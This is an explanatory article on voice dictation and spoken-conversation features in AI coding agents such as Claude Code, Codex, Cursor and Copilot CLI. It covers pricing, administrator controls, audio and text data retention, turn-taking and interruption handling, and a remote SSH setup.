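Hall reported that at launch, voice mode cost nothing extra and was meant for the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Transcription is still free. It uses no Claude messages or tokens (the small pieces of text by which Anthropic measures use) and doesn't count towards a subscriber's limits, which are shown in `/usage`. Once the user sends the transcript, it counts the same as a typed request.

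Anthropic has since added a plan called Ultra, which is listed with Pro and Max in the 9 November release notes. The current documentation lists a Claude.ai account as a requirement but doesn't specify a plan, so Ultra subscribers can presumably use voice mode too. It's unclear from the documentation whether people with free accounts can use it.

API customers can't pay separately for voice mode. A company that uses Claude Code through Bedrock would have to buy Claude subscriptions for the developers who want it, and those developers' requests to Claude would then also go to Anthropic rather than Amazon.

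### How an organisation can turn it off

Administrators can block voice mode for their organisation. Developers who then try to use it see the message "Voice mode is disabled by your organization's policy", and Anthropic tells them to contact their administrator. The voice mode documentation doesn't explain where administrators find the switch, or whether it exists on both the Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code can download an organisation's restrictions, a feature Anthropic extended to Team accounts on 5 March. The voice mode block may reach developers' machines this way.

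The privacy setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` stops usage statistics, error reports and surveys. It may not stop dictation, which Anthropic doesn't list among the things it blocks. An administrator who needs to be sure can turn on the setting and then try `/voice`, or deny terminal programs microphone access on the company's computers.

Some companies also run a proxy that decrypts web traffic for security software to inspect. Dictation can fail behind such a proxy with a certificate error, because Claude Code doesn't recognise the certificate that the proxy presents in place of Anthropic's. The block is accidental rather than a policy, and it may end when someone fixes the certificate problem.

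### What happens to the audio

A dictated request reaches Anthropic first as audio, while the user is speaking, and again as text, when the user sends it to Claude.

Checking the transcript before sending it therefore helps catch errors but does little to protect secrets. If a developer reads out a password by mistake, they can press Esc to discard the transcript, or delete the password from the prompt so that Claude doesn't see it, but the audio has already left the computer and gone to the speech recogniser.

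For data handling, the voice mode documentation links to *Data usage*, which had nothing about audio or voice in its May 2026 version. Two Anthropic help articles are more informative. According to *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, which covers personal accounts, Anthropic deletes the recording after converting it to text and doesn't use people's voices to train its models. The article for business customers, *What Personal data is collected when using dictation*, contains the same two promises.

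Both articles, however, are about dictation in the Claude mobile apps. The one for personal accounts has a note at the top that extends it to Claude Code, but the same note appears on other articles about personal accounts and may be standard wording. Anthropic hasn't explicitly promised to delete recordings from Claude Code, though it would be surprising if it kept them while deleting those from the mobile apps.

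Even for the mobile apps, the articles leave out details that a cautious company would want to know:

- They give no time limit for deleting a recording, which could mean seconds or days.
- They don't cover recordings that the user cancels or that the recogniser fails to transcribe.
- They don't rule out employees listening to a recording before Anthropic deletes it.
- They don't name any outside company that handles the sound.

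The last point matters because it is uncertain who supplies the recogniser. If Deepgram or another company received the recordings on its own servers, its practices would matter as well as Anthropic's.

### What happens to the text

After the user sends a dictated request, its text becomes part of the session, and Anthropic applies the same rules as for typed text. These depend on the account, as Anthropic explains:

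| Account | How long Anthropic keeps the text | Whether Anthropic trains models on it |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro or Max, with training allowed | 5 years | Yes |
| Free, Pro or Max, with training refused | 30 days | No, apart from the safety exception below |
| Team or Enterprise | 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |

Users of personal accounts can choose in their privacy settings whether Anthropic may train models on their data, and can change this setting at any time. Even if they refuse, the company may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that help its safety team detect misuse, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

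Enterprise customers can also arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store the text on its servers after processing it. Anthropic's account team has to turn this on separately for each organisation. *Data usage* doesn't specify whether zero data retention covers voice recordings, so a customer that depends on it should ask before allowing voice mode.

Users can extend these periods without meaning to. When someone uses the `/feedback` command to report a problem, Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. If a user agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and doesn't train on it.

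Claude Code also saves each session on the developer's computer so that the developer can resume it. It stores the session as unencrypted text in `~/.claude/projects/` and keeps it for 30 days by default. Anyone who can read those files can read what the developer dictated. The setting `cleanupPeriodDays` changes how long the files are kept.

### Transcribing on the developer's own computer

Speech recognition can also run on the user's own computer, for example with OpenAI's free recogniser, Whisper. It comes in sizes from 39 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to about 1.55 billion. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 80 megabytes to 3 gigabytes. The larger versions make fewer mistakes but need more memory and processing power, which leaves less on a laptop for the project's tests and anything else the developer is running.

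A smaller recogniser can also be less accurate. In Chiba and colleagues' command-line tests, the agent did much worse with Parakeet, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, than with Gemini, which runs on Google's servers. The tests didn't include Anthropic's recogniser, so they don't show how much accuracy a local version of voice mode would lose.

Local transcription keeps the audio on the computer, along with anything the developer says and then deletes before sending. This protection is limited because Claude itself runs on a server. The finished request and the parts of the code that Claude reads must still leave the computer, and Claude Code still can't be used offline.

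The audio can still be worth protecting, because a voice can identify the speaker and carries hints about their accent, mood and health that don't appear in the text. A recording may also include people who never agreed to use Claude Code. If a nearby colleague mentions a customer's name or someone's salary while a developer is dictating, Anthropic receives that too, and the recogniser may add it to the prompt.

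Tap mode carries more risk of this than hold mode, because a nearby conversation could keep a forgotten recording going until the two-minute limit. Recording may also raise legal issues. California, for example, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A lawyer would need to advise on whether a remark picked up in an open-plan office counts as part of one.

For a company that already uses Claude Code through Anthropic, voice mode adds little risk to the code. An eleven-word request about authentication middleware reveals far less than the middleware, which Claude has to read anyway. The new risk is that the microphone will pick up other people in the room. A headset, a quiet place to dictate and a rule against tap mode in shared offices would remove much of that risk. A company whose staff discuss patients' or clients' information aloud has a stronger reason to block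 voice mode until Anthropic gives written answers to its questions about recordings.

Companies that use Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry don't have that choice, but their developers can still dictate with a separate program that runs on the laptop and types the words into the terminal. This works with any kind of sign-in, so it also suits subscribers who don't want to send Anthropic their voices. The developer loses the automatic hints about project and branch names and may have to correct more technical terms. Some dictation programs also transcribe on a server, which would send the recordings to a different company, so it is worth checking how a program works before using it.

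## Coding tools that talk back

Claude Code turns speech into text but never answers aloud. Two competing tools can speak their answers. On 18 September 2026 OpenAI added experimental spoken conversations to the terminal version of Codex. On 6 November Cursor, a code editor with its own coding agent, introduced voice calls in which developers can talk to the agent while it works.

A tool that answers aloud has to detect when the user has finished speaking and stop talking when the user interrupts. It also has to select what is worth saying about a job that may take ten minutes and change a dozen files.

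### Knowing when to answer

A developer using Claude Code marks the end of a recording with a key. In a hands-free conversation, the program has to infer when the speaker has finished, usually from silence. It has to wait long enough to avoid interrupting people who are thinking, but a longer wait delays every reply. People in conversation typically answer each other after about a fifth of a second, so even a one-second wait feels slow.

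Suppose the program starts responding after 0.7 seconds of silence. A developer says "use the new token validation helper", pauses for a second to think, and adds "but leave the admin login alone". The program responds during the pause. In a chat this is a nuisance, but a coding agent may already be editing the admin login by the time the developer finishes. Some programs also check whether the words so far form a complete sentence. That would help if the developer paused after "use the new", but here the words before the pause are already a complete sentence.

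OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which announced the voice models now behind ChatGPT Voice, describes how the company's own systems dealt with this problem. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of three models: one transcribed the speech, a language model composed a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The delays add up, so if the silence takes 0.7 seconds, the transcript 0.2, the first sentence of the reply 0.6 and the first sound 0.3 (invented but plausible figures), the user waits 1.8 seconds. The transcript also loses the speaker's tone, so a doubtful "fine" looks the same as a cheerful one.

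Advanced Voice Mode came next and used a single model to take in and produce sound. It was quicker but still relied on silence as its cue to speak, so a short pause or some background noise could make it interrupt.

GPT-Live, released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. This lets it stay silent when the user pauses, or say "mhmm" without taking over the conversation. OpenAI tested it on conversation rather than coding, and people strongly preferred it to Advanced Voice Mode after talking to both for five to ten minutes.

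This freedom leads to mistakes that aren't possible with a silence timer. During the preview, Willison, a programmer and blogger, found that GPT-Live interrupted to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes. He reported the bug, and it now seems to happen less often.

### Handling interruptions

To detect an interruption, a program has to keep its microphone on while it speaks, so the microphone also picks up the program's own voice from the loudspeaker. The standard remedy is echo cancellation, which subtracts the audio the program is playing from the microphone signal, leaving sound that may be the user speaking.

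Once the program detects the user's voice, it stops playing the model's speech. It should also correct its record of the conversation to match what was played, because models usually generate speech faster than it plays. If the model has generated six sentences and the user interrupts after the second, the user hasn't heard a warning in the fifth. If that warning stays in the record, the model may not repeat it.

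When a developer tells a coding agent to "stop", it can mean "stop talking" or "stop changing my files", an ambiguity that rarely arises with ordinary voice assistants. A developer who interrupts a progress report to ask a question probably wants the work to continue, but one who has just heard the name of the wrong file wants it to stop immediately. Using separate models for the conversation and the coding at least makes it possible to stop one without the other.

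### A fast voice and a slow agent

A model that answers within a second can't also spend ten minutes reading a project, so OpenAI split the two jobs. GPT-Live handles the conversation and passes hard questions to a stronger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. GPT-Live keeps talking while the stronger model works, then reports the result. OpenAI can replace the stronger model without changing the voice.

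Cursor's voice calls have the same structure, as Cursor's *Voice Chat with Agents* (2026) explains. A developer who wanted the middleware change from Anthropic's example would go through roughly these steps:

1. With the agent idle and the message box empty, the developer clicks "Start voice chat".
2. The developer describes the change aloud. A voice agent listens and replies, then hands the work to the coding agent in the same chat.
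3. The coding agent searches the project and edits the files. Along the way it speaks short progress notes of its own.
4. Meanwhile the developer can ask the voice agent what changed in a diff, how a run is going, or what someone said in an earlier call with this agent.
5. When the work is done, the coding agent gives a brief spoken answer. The full reply is there in writing.

If several agents are working on a project, the developer can switch between them during the call. The feature works in the desktop app, on the web and on iPhones, where saying "Hey Siri, call Cursor" starts a call with a new agent. That makes it more hands-free than Claude Code's two recording modes, which both start with a key press.

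The hand-over in the second step also adds a new way for a request to go wrong. In Claude Code's hold mode, the developer can read the transcript before Claude acts on it. In a voice call, another model relays the request to the coding agent, and Cursor's announcement doesn't explain whether that model passes on the developer's exact words or its own summary. A summary could omit an instruction such as "leave the admin login alone". The developer can ask the voice agent to repeat the instruction before the work starts.

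The voice comes from Grok Voice, a product of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. xAI's *Grok Voice* describes it as full-duplex, with a delay of less than a second. Cursor promises that voice chat keeps no data when the user has turned on Privacy Mode, but its announcement gives no retention period for people who leave it off. Cursor's general zero-retention policy also doesn't apply to customers who use their own API keys, or to certain models, off by default, whose providers insist on keeping data. A provider could therefore keep a record of the coding half of a call even if none is kept of the spoken half.

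Cursor built all this fairly quickly. In July 2026 a user on its forum asked for a way to plan software with the agent while driving. The reply, in *Cursor app with voice-chat function*, was that the iPhone app had dictation but no spoken answers, and that the company had the idea in mind. In earlier releases Cursor called its dictation "Voice Mode", much as Anthropic does in Claude Code. Cursor now calls that feature "dictation" and the new one "voice chat".

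### Spoken conversation in Codex

OpenAI offers spoken conversation with Codex in two places. The first was the ChatGPT desktop app, which gained ChatGPT Voice on 23 July 2026. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) describes people talking to their computers in a stream of consciousness while the AI completes tasks. Users can direct several Codex agents at once by voice, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Android Authority. OpenAI explains in its help pages that the spoken version has the same tools and permissions as the typed one.

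The terminal version followed on 18 September, in Codex 0.155.0. Developers on supported builds turn it on through the `/experimental` menu and start a conversation with `/voice`. Codex displays a live transcript as they talk. In Claude Code, the same command turns on dictation, without spoken replies.

*Voice-Driven Development* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes an earlier conversational mode in the Codex terminal and a push-to-talk mode that only transcribed speech. According to the guide, a release of 21 July let developers talk with Codex while it ran commands, and let Codex narrate what it was doing.

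Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's notes, shows that development continued through the autumn. A fix on 5 November made Codex save finished speech to the chat history during long conversations. A week later, Codex began accepting recordings as attachments when the chosen model can process audio. The model then processes the recording directly, without a separate speech recogniser that might misspell a file name.

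On 18 November OpenAI added support for setting up terminal voice calls through WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video. WebRTC normally skips audio that arrives too late. A WebSocket, which Claude Code uses for dictation, delivers everything in order, so one lost piece holds up the rest. Dictation needs every word and can tolerate a delay, but in a conversation a delay does more harm than a tiny gap. *Voice-Driven Development* dates Codex's move to WebRTC to April, so the November change may apply only to the new calls.

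### Using a laptop's microphone with a remote agent

Claude Code's voice mode doesn't work over SSH because the remote machine has no microphone. Levallois, the nocodefunctions blogger, got round this problem with Codex by installing it on both a laptop and a server and letting the laptop handle the sound.

On the server, Levallois started Codex as a background service:

`codex app-server --listen ws://127.0.0.1:14500`

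The address 127.0.0.1 always means "this same machine", and 14500 is a port, a numbered entrance for network connections. The service therefore accepts connections only from the server itself, and strangers on the internet can't reach it. An SSH tunnel then links port 14500 on the laptop to port 14500 on the server, through the encrypted connection the developer already uses to sign in. On the laptop, a second command opens the Codex screen and connects it to the tunnel:

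`codex --remote ws://127.0.0.1:14500 --cd /home/my-user`

The last part names the folder on the server where Codex should work. From then on, the laptop records the developer and plays the replies, while Codex reads files and runs commands on the server. F8 starts or ends the conversation and F9 mutes the microphone. The developer can still type.

This works because part of Codex runs on the laptop, where the microphone is. Anthropic could presumably divide Claude Code in a similar way.

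After an hour, Levallois thought the voice made the work feel like talking to a colleague, and liked that Codex replied when spoken to without prolonging the conversation. This is one enthusiastic user's first impression of a new feature, and the post doesn't compare the resulting code with code produced from typed requests.

### Other terminal agents

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, offers only dictation. The developer holds the space bar to record, as in Claude Code. For longer requests, the developer presses Ctrl+X and then V to start recording, and any key to stop. Unlike the second tap in Claude Code's tap mode, the key press that stops recording only inserts the text, so the developer can still check it.

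The larger difference is that Copilot CLI transcribes speech on the developer's computer and sends no audio over the network, according to GitHub's *Use voice input with Copilot CLI*. Developers first download a multilingual, English or Spanish recogniser. Voice input doesn't work on Macs with Intel processors. GitHub's documentation gives no error rates to compare with those of Anthropic's server.

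Copilot CLI also has an optional `/refine` command, which removes filler words and false starts, applies the speaker's corrections and groups related points. If someone says "rename it to session, no, to login session", the refined request should contain only the second name. Condensing spoken requests lowered scores in Hu and colleagues' tests, but `/refine` runs before the request is sent, so the developer can read the result and restore anything missing.

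Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, has had dictation since July 2026. Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists dozens of changes to the terminal program from 21 October to 5 November, and none concerns spoken replies. An earlier release could have added spoken replies, but there is no sign of that in these notes.

There is less evidence about Google's terminal agent, Antigravity CLI. Levallois wrote in September that, as far as he knew, neither Google nor Anthropic had voice commands in the terminal. He was wrong about Anthropic, whose dictation was six months old by then, so his statement is weak evidence about Google.

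### Claude's own voice

Anthropic's Claude app has a voice mode, which until 24 July 2026 ran only on Haiku, the company's smallest and fastest line of models. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful*, reported that users could now choose the stronger Sonnet and Opus models and have Claude work in connected apps such as Slack, Notion and a calendar. In a short test, Claude read out Gangwar's phone reminders and picked out one about booking film tickets.

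Voice mode is in beta and open to both free and paid accounts. As of November, it still didn't offer Claude Fable, according to Anthropic's *Use voice mode*. In the default hands-free setting, Claude listens continuously and answers at natural pauses. If Claude keeps interrupting, Anthropic suggests pausing less between thoughts, finding a quieter place, or switching to push-to-talk, where the user holds a button while speaking.

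The same help article says that Claude Code and Cowork support dictation but not spoken conversation. In "the new Claude experience", it says, voice mode works in any conversation, even while Claude is busy with a task. So Anthropic has already combined talking with longer work in its main app, but not in Claude Code. The article doesn't explain the difference or give a date for changing it.

Developers can use a separate program to make Claude Code speak. Botmonster Tech's *Voicebox clones your voice and gives it to Claude Code* (2026) describes a free program that runs on the developer's computer and connects to coding agents through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for giving agents extra tools. The developer records a sample of a voice, and the agent can then send text to Voicebox to be read aloud in an imitation of that voice. Voicebox doesn't handle turn-taking, so a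 developer who also used Claude Code's dictation would hear answers but would still press a key to reply.

### The tools compared

| Tool | Type | Where it runs | Speaks | Talking during a run | Stated data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Dictation | Terminal and VS Code, with a local microphone | No | Yes, by dictating further messages | Anthropic promises to delete dictation recordings after transcription, in articles about its mobile apps |
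| Copilot CLI | Dictation | Terminal | No | Not stated | Audio stays on the user's computer |
| Grok Build | Dictation | Terminal | Not in the autumn release notes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cursor voice chat | Conversation | Desktop, web and iPhone | Yes | Yes | None with Privacy Mode on |
| Codex `/voice` | Conversation, experimental | Terminal, including remote agents | Yes | Yes | Chat history keeps the transcript; no period stated for audio |
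| ChatGPT Voice with Codex | Conversation | ChatGPT desktop app | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Claude app | Conversation | Phone, desktop and web | Yes | Yes, in the new Claude experience | Chat history keeps the transcript; no period stated for audio |

Conversation also tends to cost more than dictation. Unlike dictation in Claude Code, spoken conversations in the Claude app count towards a subscriber's limits. OpenAI sets separate prices and limits for voice in its desktop app. xAI charges other companies $0.05 a minute for Grok Voice, or $3 an hour, though Cursor's announcement mentions no extra charge to developers.

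### What to hear and what to read

A spoken progress report is useful because the developer can hear it while reading something else. "The tests pass except for two in the login module" takes about four seconds to say. A 300-word written summary would take two minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, but most people could read it in little more than a minute and could skip to the part they cared about. This is presumably why Cursor's agent speaks a short update instead of its full reply.

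Code is even harder to follow by ear, because a listener can't glance back at line 12 while hearing line 40. Developers also can't rely on hearing a change read back to catch a word the agent misheard. A developer who said "fifteen" may well hear "fifteen" when the agent says "fifty", though the difference is easy to see on a screen.

The conversational tools therefore still use the screen. OpenAI's *Using voice*, a guide to the desktop app, describes how progress and finished files stay visible while the user talks. *Full Conversational Voice Mode for Cursor Agents*, a request on Cursor's forum, proposes the same combination of speech and screen. In its example, the user asks for price cards that "feel more premium", the agent briefly lists what it changed, and the user looks at the refreshed page and replies that the shadow is too strong.

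That exchange works because anyone can judge a shadow by looking at it. A developer can't check the middleware change this way, because the sign-in page looks the same whether the new helper checks tokens properly or accepts expired ones. The developer has to read the diff and run the tests. The user who wanted to plan software while driving could discuss a design and even start the work from the car, but would have to wait until after the drive to review it.
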